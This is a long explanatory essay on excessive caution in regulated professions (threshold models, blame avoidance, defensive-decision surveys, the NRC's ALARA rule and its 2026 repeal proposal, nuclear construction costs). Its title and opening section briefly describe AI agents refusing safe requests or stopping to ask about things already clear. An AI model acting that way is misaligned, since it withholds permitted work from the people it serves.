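# The Costs of Excessive Caution in Regulated Professions, and What They Suggest for AI Agents

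## When is caution excessive, and whom does it protect?

Caution is excessive when acting would have had a better expected result for everyone affected than holding back. The problem matters most in professions where one person decides about risks that fall on others, as when an official licenses a reactor, a regulator approves a medicine, or a doctor decides whether to order another scan. Economists, psychologists and legal scholars have studied such decisions for decades. Many argue that decision-makers are held responsible for the harm they allow far more often than for the benefits they withhold, and so refuse, delay and double-check more than the public would want.

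Critics of nuclear regulation argue that ALARA, the rule that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable", leads to excessive caution. Critics of drug regulators make the same argument about drug lag, the delay between when a medicine could have been available and when it was approved. In hospitals the concern is defensive medicine, care that doctors order or avoid mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. A similar concern now arises when AI agents, AI models that carry out tasks by using software tools, refuse safe requests or stop to ask about things that are already clear.

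Some caution is worth its cost, so the charge of excess needs a standard.

### Errors of action and errors of inaction

An error of action is going ahead when holding back would have been better, such as approving a harmful drug. An error of inaction is the reverse, such as delaying a useful drug. Both can cause deaths, and a death from delay is as bad as a death from a side effect.

The harm from wrongly approving a drug is easier to trace than the harm from wrongly delaying one. When a regulator approves a drug that damages the liver, doctors can name the patients, lawyers can connect the injuries to the drug, and journalists can find the official who signed the approval. When the regulator delays a drug that prevents heart attacks, nobody can tell which patients it would have saved, because people were having heart attacks anyway. The number of those patients can only be estimated statistically,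 by comparison with a world in which the drug arrived sooner. A wrong refusal also tends to go unnoticed, because a drug that nobody takes produces no record of what it would have done.

*Asymmetric accountability*, an opinion essay on the economics site Econlib, uses the term for situations where one kind of error is visible and can end a career, while the other is diffuse and nobody's fault in particular. The essay attributes the resulting delays to rational self-protection, not incompetence. It argues from incentives but doesn't measure how strong they are.

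Psychologists have proposed that the imbalance also arises because people care more about identifiable victims than about statistical ones. In *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) found that laboratory subjects compensated people for lost money more readily if it was already settled who the losers were than if this was still undecided. Two later attempts to replicate related findings failed. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, records that Maier and colleagues (2024) found no effect when they reran a well-known 2007 experiment on charitable giving. Another entry, FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, records that Majumder and colleagues (2024) found no difference between people's willingness to give to a single identified victim and to a single unidentified one.

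Sympathy therefore supports the argument only weakly. Accountability supports it better because, whatever anyone feels, an identifiable victim can sue, complain or testify at a hearing, and a statistical victim cannot.

### The risk threshold

Suppose that an action either succeeds, with benefit B, or fails, with harm H, and that holding back brings neither. If p is the probability of harm, the expected value of acting is (1 − p)B − pH. That is above zero when

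p < B/(B + H).

The right-hand side is the risk threshold, the probability of harm above which a decision-maker should decline to act. If the harm would be nine times the benefit, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

Medicine has long used this idea. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applied it to deciding when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the same condition in another form, because treatment harms the patient who does not have the disease, so the probability of harm is one minus the probability of disease.

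So far the decision-maker weighs benefit and harm as the people affected would. Now let the decision-maker feel only a share b of any benefit lost and a share a of any harm done. The private threshold becomes

bB/(bB + aH).

If B = 1 and H = 9, as before, but the decision-maker feels the whole harm (a = 1) and only a tenth of the lost benefit (b = 0.1), the private threshold is 0.1/(0.1 + 9), or about 1.1%. The decision-maker will refuse every case with a risk between 1.1% and 10%, although acting in those cases would do more good than harm on average. Each refusal of a case with a 5% risk, for example, deprives the people affected of an expected net benefit of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5.

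| Risk of harm | Expected value of acting, for everyone | The same, as the decision-maker feels it | What the decision-maker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 | Acts |
| 2% | +0.80 | −0.08 | Refuses |
| 5% | +0.50 | −0.36 | Refuses |
| 9% | +0.10 | −0.72 | Refuses |
| 15% | −0.50 | −1.27 | Refuses, rightly |

Refusing the safest cases in the band does the most harm. The public loses 0.80 per refusal at a risk of 2%, but only 0.10 at 9%. A distorted threshold does no harm when no cases fall between the two thresholds, so a frightened official who sees only very safe or very dangerous applications will decide them all correctly.

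Only the ratio of a to b matters. An official who feels one percent of the harm and one percent of the lost benefit has the right threshold, even though both shares are small. An official who feels none of the lost benefit has a threshold of zero and, on purely private grounds, should never approve anything risky. The private threshold can also be too high. A salesperson on commission who will have moved on before the product fails might have a = 0.1 and b = 1, which raises the threshold to about 53%. Liability and blame exist partly to prevent such recklessness, and removing them does not by itself make a and b equal.

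### Why blame may outweigh credit

The best-known account of why officeholders might feel harm more than benefit is Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), which argued that politicians care mainly about escaping blame for unpopular actions and less about claiming credit for popular ones. Weaver traced this to a "negativity bias" among voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians respond by keeping awkward questions off the agenda, finding scapegoats, passing decisions to someone else, or switching to a more popular position. Keeping questions off the agenda and passing on decisions both look like caution from outside, since the politician does not decide.

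It is less certain that voters punish governments as Weaver supposed. *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* (Wenzelburger, 2014) points to findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare benefits, even though such cuts impose visible losses on many people. Fear of blame can still govern behaviour where actual blame is rare, but *a* then describes what the decision-maker expects, which may be well above what experience would justify.

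Officials who issue licences and permits seldom face voters, but they do face courts, auditors and legislative committees. *Burocrazia difensiva cause indicatori e rimedi* (2021), an Italian paper, sets out a law-and-economics model of "defensive bureaucracy", meaning needless delay and overly cautious decisions. One cause in the model is uncertainty about how a judge will later assess the official's conduct. Unclear rules push anyone towards too much precaution, but they push public officials harder because officials do not bear the costs of being too careful (b is close to zero in the notation above).

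Blame can also come from interest groups. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a regulator who wants to serve the public but also cares about a professional reputation. The regulator can make a tough decision, such as opening a review that could cut an electricity company's prices, or a generous one, such as leaving prices alone. The company knows its own costs, but the regulator has only an imperfect estimate of them. If the company threatens to publicise every decision that is wrongly tough but none that is wrongly generous, regulators who doubt their own judgement will make generous decisions to protect their reputations.

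Leaver tested the model on US state utility commissions and the electricity companies they oversee. She reasoned that commissioners with longer terms worry less about their reputation with future employers, so they should open more reviews when companies' costs are falling. A rival theory, that companies buy regulators' favour and can do so more cheaply when terms are long, predicts fewer reviews. Leaver found that longer terms were associated with more reviews when costs were falling, and an extra year of term with savings of about $20 a year for the average household. Not opening reviews had been safer for the commissioners but had left customers paying more.

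### Surveys of defensive decisions

A decision is defensive when people choose an option to protect themselves from blame, even though they believe another would be better for those they serve. Someone who chooses the cautious option because they wrongly think it is best has made a mistake, not a defensive decision.

Because decision-makers' beliefs are hard to observe, researchers have mostly asked people about their own decisions. In *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers at six levels of a large German public administration. The researchers explained what a defensive decision is and asked each manager how many of their ten most important decisions in the past twelve months "had a defensive component". The average answer was 2.5. Eighty percent of the managers reported at least one such decision, and 17% said that at least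 half of their decisions had a defensive component.

The sample was not random. Superiors passed the invitation to their subordinates, and the researchers estimate that it reached between 1,500 and 2,700 of the organisation's roughly 20,000 managers. They regard their figures as conservative, because superiors who feared embarrassing answers may not have forwarded the invitation and because people tend to under-report defensive decisions. But the figures could also be too high, because the question began with a statement that such decisions are frequent, and because self-protection need not have been the deciding factor in a decision with "a defensive component".

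The managers' examples show that much of this behaviour has little to do with physical risk or the law. Thirty-five percent of the examples involved avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and another 19% involved pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague in post to avoid a confrontation, and parts of the team's services stalled for sixteen months. Unlike doctors, most of the managers did not see legal consequences as an important driver. Artinger and colleagues also stress that defensive decisions are not necessarily risk-averse. An investment manager who bought overvalued assets before the 2008 financial crisis because everyone else was buying them made a defensive decision that raised the firm's risk. The German figures therefore support the claim that self-protection is common at work, but they do not measure how often officials are too careful about public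 safety.

Managers whose teams looked for the cause of a failure rather than a culprit reported fewer defensive decisions. The correlation was moderate, at −0.31, and a single survey cannot show which came first. Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive decision making*, used a new questionnaire scale and studied 153 people in two waves. Psychological safety, the shared belief that team members can take personal risks without punishment, was associated with less defensive decision-making, and job insecurity was associated with more. The two-wave design makes reverse causation less likely, but the study was not an experiment.

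Italian evidence suggests that estimates of defensive behaviour depend heavily on how officials are asked. Decarolis (2020), in *Indagine sull'amministrazione difensiva*, surveyed 538 officials who run public procurement procedures. Between 10% and 20% of them chose the defensive option when given concrete scenarios. When asked for their impression of real decisions, both their own and their organisation's, they estimated that 30% to 50% were defensive. The first figure counts officials and the second counts decisions, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but the gap is a reason not to treat self-reported rates as a measure of conduct. Between 30% and 50% of these officials also said they held insurance against personal liability, so they were at least worried enough to spend money on it.

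### Telling self-protection from other reasons for caution

An official who refuses a case with a 5% risk, when the formula sets the threshold at 10%, may be protecting their own career. There can also be two other, more respectable reasons for the same refusal.

One possibility is that the public wants the extra safety and accepts its drawbacks, which would mean that H, the harm of treatment, was set too low. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this in the medical threshold by multiplying the harm of treatment by the relative value the patient places on it. A patient who dreads a bleed from a blood thinner twice as much as the clot it prevents should accept the drug only at twice the probability of disease required by a patient who dreads both equally. A doctor who withholds the drug at that patient's wish has served the patient, even if the record looks the same as that of a colleague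 who withheld it for fear of a lawsuit.

Caution can also be prudent when nobody knows the risk. Uncertainty about p justifies delay when waiting will bring information, but it does not by itself justify refusal, because a decision-maker who must choose once and for all can use the average. Suppose, with B = 1 and H = 9 as before, that the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 17%. The average is 9%, just under the threshold, and acting at once is worth 0.10. If a trial could first reveal the true figure, the decision-maker would act only when the risk was 1%, and the expected value would be half of 0.90, or 0.45. The trial is therefore worth running if its total burden, including any harm from the delay, is less than 0.35. Pauker and Kassirer formalised the same point for diagnosis with two thresholds. Under their rule, a doctor withholds treatment when the probability of disease is below the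 lower threshold, treats without further tests when it is above the upper one, and tests only in between.

Each explanation predicts different behaviour. If decision-makers are protecting themselves, their choices should change when the law or the organisation changes who takes the blame, even if the risk to the public stays the same. If they are being prudent because evidence is limited, they should be trying to gather more, and should become less cautious as reassuring evidence accumulates. A rule that stays equally strict after decades of reassuring data needs some other justification. If the public wants the extra safety, people who bear both the risk and the downsides of caution themselves should make similar choices when they understand the facts.

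Economists use the value of a statistical life to measure how much the public will pay for small reductions in the risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life. It does not put a price on any particular person's life. Analysts who follow the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) use such figures to compare the costs and benefits of regulations and investments. The department currently sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

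By this measure, a safety rule that costs $3 million for each death it prevents is well worth the money, but one that costs $300 million is hard to defend as something the public wants, particularly if the same money would prevent more deaths elsewhere. The measure is little help in closer cases. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) had analysts repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million, a range wide enough to reverse many conclusions. People may also want more protection for some groups or against some kinds of death. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to value a child's life at twice an adult's, the economist W. Kip Viscusi objected that the approach had "no sound rationale", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

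To detect self-protection, researchers look at conduct when the incentives change. Battini and Decarolis's *Defensive Administration* compares the timing of calls for tenders for public works in Italy with how actively the Court of Auditors intervened, to measure the effect of officials' fear on an important part of the economy. But conduct can be ambiguous. In an AMSE seminar abstract, James Fenske describes a reform at India's environmental regulator that was meant to let junior officers decide low-stakes permit applications. Junior officers took over these decisions at only about two thirds of the rate the reform prescribed, and the researchers argue that senior officers kept the applications with the worst potential consequences. A senior officer might do that to avoid blame for a junior's mistake, or because those applications required more experience.

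The strongest evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a change in law or circumstance affects similar groups differently, so researchers can measure its effect without running a trial. Suppose one region shields its officials from personal liability and a similar region does not. The average time to decide a permit then falls from twelve months to nine in the first region, and from twelve to eleven in the second. The first region would probably have improved by one month without the shield, so the shield accounts for the other two. This inference holds only if the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

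Researchers then have to check what happened to the people the caution was supposed to protect. If accidents do not rise in the region with the shield, the two-month delay mostly protected officials. If they do rise, the threat of blame was protecting the public, and researchers have to judge whether preventing those accidents justified the delay. This comparison is difficult when harms are rare. If one permit in ten thousand leads to a serious accident, a region that issues a few thousand permits a year could double its accident rate without a detectable change in the data, so a finding of "no detectable harm" means little unless the sample was large enough to reveal an increase.

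## What does ALARA require, and how could it become a ratchet?

Large doses of radiation cause cancer, but at the doses most nuclear workers receive, any extra cancers are too few to distinguish from those that would have occurred anyway. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors and radioactive materials, sets fixed dose limits. It also imposes ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), a duty to keep doses further below those limits where reasonable. Critics argue that this duty has no stopping point and has become a regulatory ratchet, a process that readily adds requirements and rarely removes them. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the ALARA duty.

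### Doses and legal limits

American regulators measure radiation dose in rem. One rem equals 1,000 millirem, or 10 millisieverts in international units. For cancer risk, they use the "effective dose", which adjusts for the type of radiation and the organs exposed so that different exposures can be compared. Natural sources such as radon and cosmic rays give the average American about 0.3 rem a year.

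High doses of radiation damage tissue, for example by burning the skin. These injuries occur only above a threshold dose, so a regulator can be confident of preventing them by setting a limit below it. Cancer is harder to prevent with a limit because a larger dose raises the probability of cancer, not its severity, and nobody has established a dose below which radiation adds no risk.

A nuclear worker may receive up to 5 rem a year and a member of the public up to 100 millirem, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC says it set the workers' limit in 1991 to make the risk of fatal cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in industries that do not involve radiation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, was then lowering its recommendation to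 2 rem a year averaged over five years, but the NRC chose not to adopt it. The limits therefore reflect how much risk the regulator accepts rather than the dose at which harm begins.

### The linear no-threshold model

The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that no dose is free of risk. It lets regulators add up small doses across many people. They measure the total in person-rem, where one person-rem is one rem received by one person or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people.

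The NRC uses a risk of 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ cancer deaths per person-rem, an estimate from the Environmental Protection Agency. If 10,000 people each receive one rem, the model predicts 10,000 × 0.00058 = 5.8 deaths. It predicts the same number if a million people each receive a hundredth of a rem.

Such predictions are almost impossible to check directly. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, so a group of 10,000 would have about 2,000 such deaths without any extra radiation. Chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about 40, which would hide an increase of 5.8. Smoking, diet and other differences between groups make the increase even harder to detect.

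According to an ICRP passage that the NRC quotes, cancer risk among survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan is proportional to dose down to roughly 10 rem. Below that level, chance and small biases increasingly obscure any effect. *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at about the same dose and argues that studies of populations exposed to less cannot reliably show whether risk rises with dose in a straight line, along a curve, or only above a threshold.

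Those who doubt LNT point out that cells repair damaged DNA, which could make low doses less harmful than the model predicts. Some go further and defend hormesis, the theory that low doses are beneficial. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions that relied on hormesis, noting that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported it as a basis for regulation.

Recent evidence has been more favorable to the linear model. Nuclear News reports that two large studies of radiation workers, INWORKS and the Million Person Study, have so far found a linear association between cumulative dose and some types of cancer, even at low doses. The NRC's proposal also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that if a threshold exists, it is no higher than 1 rem. The agency finds that the linear model is still the most appropriate one available and that no alternative is ready for use in regulation. LNT remains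 unproven at the lowest doses, where the true risk could be smaller than it predicts or even zero, but it has better support than the alternatives.

In its press release, the NRC (2026) described the dose limits as "well below levels associated with known health effects". That assurance is hard to accept as it stands, because if any threshold is at most 1 rem, a worker who receives the permitted 5 rem in a year is well above it.

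### What the rule requires

By 1959 the ICRP was recommending that doses be "as low as practicable". US regulations adopted the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) between 1975 and 1976, according to the Health Physics Society, a professional association. Current federal regulations define ALARA as making "every reasonable effort" to keep exposures "as far below the dose limits in this part as is practical".

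Those words could support a demand for ever lower doses if they were the whole definition. The NRC's glossary entry, *ALARA*, also lists what a licensee must take into account: the state of technology, the cost of improvements in relation to their benefits for public health and safety, and the public interest in using nuclear energy. The Department of Energy's *As Low As Reasonably Achievable (ALARA)* described the principle as a process, not a limit, "with costs and benefits taken into account".

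A plant's operator must therefore meet the dose limits whatever the expense, but once doses are below the limits, it must decide whether a further reduction is worth the cost. Plants reduce doses by adding shielding, using remote-controlled tools, shortening workers' time near radioactive equipment, and scheduling jobs for when radiation levels are lower.

### The price of a person-rem

To balance cost against dose, a regulator needs a price for avoiding one person-rem. The NRC calculates it by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk of fatal cancer per person-rem. The current price, announced in the Federal Register (2022), is $5,200 in 2014 dollars ($9.0 million × 0.00058, rounded).

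Until 1995 the NRC used $1,000, which was meant to cover both harm to health and property damage outside the plant. It then adopted $2,000 for health effects alone, so the dollar value it placed on health effects more than doubled. A 2015 NRC draft proposed $5,100, and the final revision used a slightly higher estimate of risk.

| Version | Value of a statistical life | Risk per person-rem | Price per person-rem |
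|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | Not derived this way | Not derived this way | $1,000, including property damage |
| 1995 | $3 million | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | $2,000 |
| 2015 draft | $9.0 million | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ | $5,100 |
| 2022 | $9.0 million | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | $5,200 |

The figure has risen since 1995 because the NRC tripled the value of a statistical life, even though it lowered its estimate of the risk from radiation. With the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million, the same formula would give about $8,200.

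Suppose a plant could install shielding for $2 million, also in 2014 dollars. It would spare each of 100 workers 0.2 rem a year for 20 years, or 400 person-rem in all. Each person-rem averted would cost $5,000, just under the NRC's price, so the shielding would pass. If it spared each worker only 0.05 rem a year, it would avert 100 person-rem at $20,000 each and would fail.

Under LNT, 400 person-rem would cause an expected 0.23 deaths, so the shielding that passes costs about $8.6 million per death averted, compared with about $34 million for the shielding that fails. Neither figure depends on whether the plant is profitable or on what competing plants charge for electricity.

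The result depends on the assumed danger of low doses. If the risk per rem were half the official estimate, the price would fall to $2,600, and even the shielding that averts 400 person-rem would no longer be worth its cost. If doses below some threshold were harmless and every worker stayed below it, no spending on further reductions would be justified. Joslin and colleagues conclude that ALARA needs some estimate of how risk varies with dose, but that the estimate doesn't have to be LNT. Doubts about LNT are a reason to change the price, but not necessarily to abolish ALARA.

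### Devanney's ratchet

Jack Devanney, an engineer and critic of nuclear regulation, thinks regulators now ask "can you afford the reduction?" instead of whether its benefit exceeds its cost. In *ALARA*, he traces this change to a 1971 proposal by the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. Under this test, if a plant can meet a new requirement and still compete with other sources of electricity, the requirement is affordable, so regulators can call it reasonably achievable.

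If coal power costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a new reactor could produce electricity for 4 cents, then on Devanney's account the regulator can add 2 cents' worth of requirements before the reactor loses its customers. The regulator can add another cent's worth if engineers later find a way to save a cent, so nuclear power ends up at 6 cents however much the engineers save. If coal then falls to 5 cents, the requirements remain, so nobody orders another reactor.

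Devanney argues that this removes the reason to invest in cheaper designs, because regulation will absorb any saving. He says established companies come to favor the system because no cheaper nuclear competitor can undercut them. As evidence, he says that the costs of nuclear and coal power rose together in the 1970s, but when coal became cheaper after 1980, nuclear costs did not fall and new construction stopped.

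In a later post, Devanney describes the ratchet as a series of small steps. At each step, the regulator proposes to tighten a rule, and the applicant is not allowed to object that the change costs more than it is worth. If customers do not leave, the tighter rule becomes the starting point for the next applicant.

He attributes the regulators' behaviour to the fact that they spend other people's money. He repeats a story from the engineer Theodore Rockwell about a federal laboratory in Idaho, where a forklift carrying a badly drained cask dripped slightly contaminated water along a road. The laboratory had a half-mile trench dug along the forklift's path and sent the material away for burial. The contractor then repaved the road with local slag, which turned out to be more radioactive than the material removed. An official who gains nothing from saving money but may be blamed for contamination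 has a strong incentive to order the trench. A single anecdote cannot show how often this happens.

### Does the argument hold?

The legal definition does not support Devanney's reading of "reasonable". Under it, licensees compare the cost of an improvement with its benefit to health, and that comparison does not change when a plant becomes cheaper to build. In the example above, saving a cent per kilowatt-hour would not make it worth paying $20,000 to avert a person-rem. A fixed price per person-rem also provides a stopping point, because a licensee that makes the cheapest reductions first will eventually reach one that costs more than that price.

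But the definition contains no dollar figure, and the NRC reports that licensees vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid dose. Their own benchmarks generally "significantly exceed" the agency's price, so a plant may install the shielding that fails the NRC's test.

There can be good business reasons for doing so. A skilled welder who reaches the annual dose limit cannot do radiation work for the rest of the year, so reducing the welder's dose has value beyond health. But the NRC also describes a more defensive response, in which managers come to adopt any available dose reduction without asking whether it is worthwhile, because the standard is vague and a plant can face enforcement for doing too little. The Italian model of defensive bureaucracy described earlier predicts the same response to unclear rules.

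Others agree that practice has drifted from the text. Joslin and colleagues cite an Idaho National Laboratory report for the argument that practice has moved towards "as low as possible". Amir Bahadori, a radiation-safety specialist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that ALARA had been "consistently misinterpreted". The NRC now says that licensees and regulators have often applied such standards "without a reasonable stopping point".

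The NRC's testimony warrants some caution because the agency wrote it after a presidential order to reconsider ALARA. When the agency rejected the petitions in 2021, it answered similar complaints about excessive cost by saying that a plant complied by taking reasonable measures, not by reaching the lowest possible dose. It maintains that this description of the rule is still correct and that the problem is how people apply it. That position is coherent, but an appeal to "regulatory experience" is weaker evidence than a count of how often plants spent more than the price, along with their reasons.

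Even if the drift is real, it supports only part of Devanney's argument. A manager who fears inspectors will spend too much on reducing dose regardless of the price of coal. Devanney's ratchet also requires regulators to respond when nuclear power gets cheaper by adding requirements until its cost advantage disappears. The drift that the NRC and Joslin and colleagues describe involves no such response. Coal and nuclear costs might also have risen in parallel in the 1970s for separate reasons, which studies of plant costs are better suited to identify.

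Devanney's evidence on staffing has a similar weakness. He notes that a large American reactor typically employs at least 700 people, although fewer than 20 per shift can operate it, and that three Spanish reactors ran with 120 of their usual 850 employees during the Covid-19 pandemic. These figures show that a small staff can keep reactors running for a limited time, but not how many people a plant needs for refuelling, repairs and security over several years, or how many of the remaining jobs exist because of ALARA.

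Defenders of ALARA point to South Korea and China, where the principle has not stopped nuclear power from advancing. Devanney replies that nobody knows how cheap their plants would be without it. He adds that South Korea's president controls the nuclear regulator and can restrain it, and he suspects something similar in China. This makes his argument more plausible but narrower, because the ratchet would then depend on who can overrule the regulator as well as on the wording of the rule.

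### The move to abolish ALARA

The campaign against ALARA gained official support in 2025. Congress had already directed the NRC, in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear technology, while still ensuring adequate protection. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate radiation limits". The order gave the NRC 18 months to issue final rules, according to its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*.

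In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory published a report that argued for eliminating ALARA and recommended higher dose limits for workers and the public. The Department of Energy removed ALARA from its own radiation rules in January 2026 without a direct replacement. Joslin and colleagues report that the department's reasons included reducing "economic and operational burdens".

The NRC announced its proposal on 1 July 2026 and published it on 15 July. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called it potentially the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991. The NRC kept the main dose limits, contrary to the laboratory's recommendation. It also declined to adopt a purely pass-or-fail system, in which a plant would only have to show that doses were below a limit. Such a system would need a dose below which radiation does not cause cancer, and the agency found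 no scientific consensus that one exists.

Instead, the NRC proposed a "graded approach", under which plants would have to take more protective measures as doses rose past set levels. The agency was still working out what would be acceptable, but its example used expected doses of 100 millirem, 500 millirem and 5 rem a year. A worker might need radiation training at 100 millirem and individual monitoring at 500 millirem. At 5 rem, the plant would have to use a new procedure for extending the annual limit.

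| | Current rules | July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' annual limit | 5 rem; exceeding it needs special permission | 5 rem, but up to 10 rem in one year if the five-year average stays within the limit |
| Public's annual limit | 100 millirem | 100 millirem, with higher limits available on application in some cases |
| Duty below the limits | Every reasonable effort to reduce dose | Protective measures tied to set dose levels |
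| Annual dose to the public from radioactive releases | Constraint of 10 millirem | Constraint of 25 millirem, or more with a cost justification, but below 100 |

The proposal keeps the basic figures for the dose limits, which NRC chairman Ho Nieh said "remain unchanged", but it makes the limits easier to exceed and permits somewhat larger releases. The NRC estimates that 70 years of exposure at the new constraint would cause 0.09 fatal cancers per 100 people, compared with 0.04 at the old one.

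Existing plants could keep their current programmes. McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that Nieh does not expect major changes at large reactors already operating but thinks clearer rules could help companies design and build smaller ones faster. Bahadori called the savings the NRC expects "quite small".

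### Repair or repeal

Joslin and colleagues at the University of Illinois accept that the balancing in ALARA has weakened but want to restore it. In their version, a plant would first identify every option whose benefits exceed its costs, then choose the one with the lowest dose. It would also test its choice against several theories of low-dose risk and allow for protective measures that might work less well in practice than on paper.

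Part of Joslin and colleagues' argument is legal. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous laws. Judges will now decide for themselves what "efficient" means in the ADVANCE Act, and Joslin and colleagues expect them to look for a comparison of costs and benefits. An agency that abolishes its framework for making that comparison may have more trouble defending its decisions in court.

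Their version of ALARA would still lean towards caution. Suppose the plant in the earlier example could choose between the $2 million shielding, which averts 400 person-rem, and a $1 million alternative that averts 300. Both cost less than $5,200 per person-rem averted, so the plant would have to choose the more expensive one. The second million dollars averts only another 100 person-rem, at $10,000 each. The cheaper shielding has a net benefit of $560,000, compared with $80,000 for the more expensive one. The plant could avoid this by applying the $5,200 price to each additional reduction as well as to each option as a whole.

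The NRC considered clarifying ALARA but concluded that this would not solve the problem for good. It had already explained in 2021 that plants need not pursue the lowest possible dose, so there is some reason to doubt that another explanation would change what they do. Joslin and colleagues propose a required calculation with a published price, which would be a stronger remedy.

Repealing ALARA would matter most for dose reductions that are worth their cost but not needed to stay within a limit. Under ALARA as written, a plant should install shielding that averts 400 person-rem at $5,000 per person-rem. Under the proposal, the plant could weigh the costs and benefits and decide not to install it, as long as workers' doses stayed within the limits. The plant pays for the shielding while its workers bear the risk, so its managers may value the reduction too little. Critics of ALARA describe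 the opposite error, in which plants spend too much on reducing doses.

Bahadori says one possible check is that workers who receive more radiation may demand higher pay. They can do so only if they know their doses. Nicole Martinez, a radiation-safety specialist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, thinks workers should receive individual dosimeters at 100 millirem a year, not 500. She also objects to extending the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure. Martinez supports a graded approach in principle but suspects that some of the changes would merely introduce "a different type of subjectivity".

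Members of Congress have also questioned the proposal. Nieh (2026) refused Senator Patty Murray's request to extend the 45-day comment period, which closed on 31 August. An 18 September letter to Nieh, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), singled out the radiation proposal as a concern and asked the NRC to justify each requirement it was removing or changing.

The executive order's deadline for final rules passed on 23 November 2026, and by the start of December the NRC had not issued a final radiation rule. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, gives an expected publication date of 17 February 2027. Until a final rule takes effect, ALARA still binds the plants and other facilities that the NRC licenses.

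## How much did regulation add to the cost of nuclear plants, and what did it buy?

American utilities paid several times as much for a reactor in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, after adjusting for inflation. Safety rules multiplied over the same period, and most researchers who have studied the rise in cost attribute part of it to the rules. Their estimates differ enormously, mainly because they measured different things, and none isolates the effect of ALARA.

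### The rise in construction costs

Brian Potter reports in *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. These figures are overnight costs, which leave out interest by treating a plant as if it were built at once.

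Commonwealth Edison, which served Chicago, finished its Dresden plants in 1970–71 for $146 per kilowatt and its Byron and Braidwood plants in 1985–87 for $1,880. Its cost per kilowatt rose thirteenfold while consumer prices rose less than threefold. The physicist Bernard Cohen uses this example in a book chapter reposted online as *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012) to argue that incompetence cannot explain the increase, since the same companies had built plants cheaply before.

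American nuclear plants became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) examined 107 of them and found that overnight costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. For three of the four standard reactor designs that utilities had built in large numbers, the first plant was the cheapest.

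Construction costs largely determine the price of nuclear electricity. They can account for up to 80% of the lifetime cost of a plant's energy, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Pielke (2026) reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the two newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, or $15,700 per kilowatt with financing.

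### How rules raise costs

In the 1970s the regulator's staff began to publish guides that explained acceptable ways of meeting its rules. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff, quoted by IFP, counted 21 guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. This increase probably exaggerates the growth in regulation. Benson (2022) points out in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* that the first guides appeared only in November 1970 and that many of the early ones may have explained rules already in force.

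Reviews also became much longer after a federal court ruled in 1971 that the Atomic Energy Commission had to prepare its own environmental impact statements. Benson finds that the average operating licence review took 21 months before the ruling and 82 months for applications filed after it.

Some of the new requirements made builders strengthen structures against earthquakes, separate cables so that one fire could not disable both a safety system and its backup, and shield machinery from flying debris. According to a study that Cohen cites, requirements like these raised the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41% between the early and late 1970s, the concrete by 27%, the piping by 50% and the electrical cable by 36%. Costs rose far more than that, so most of the increase must have had other causes.

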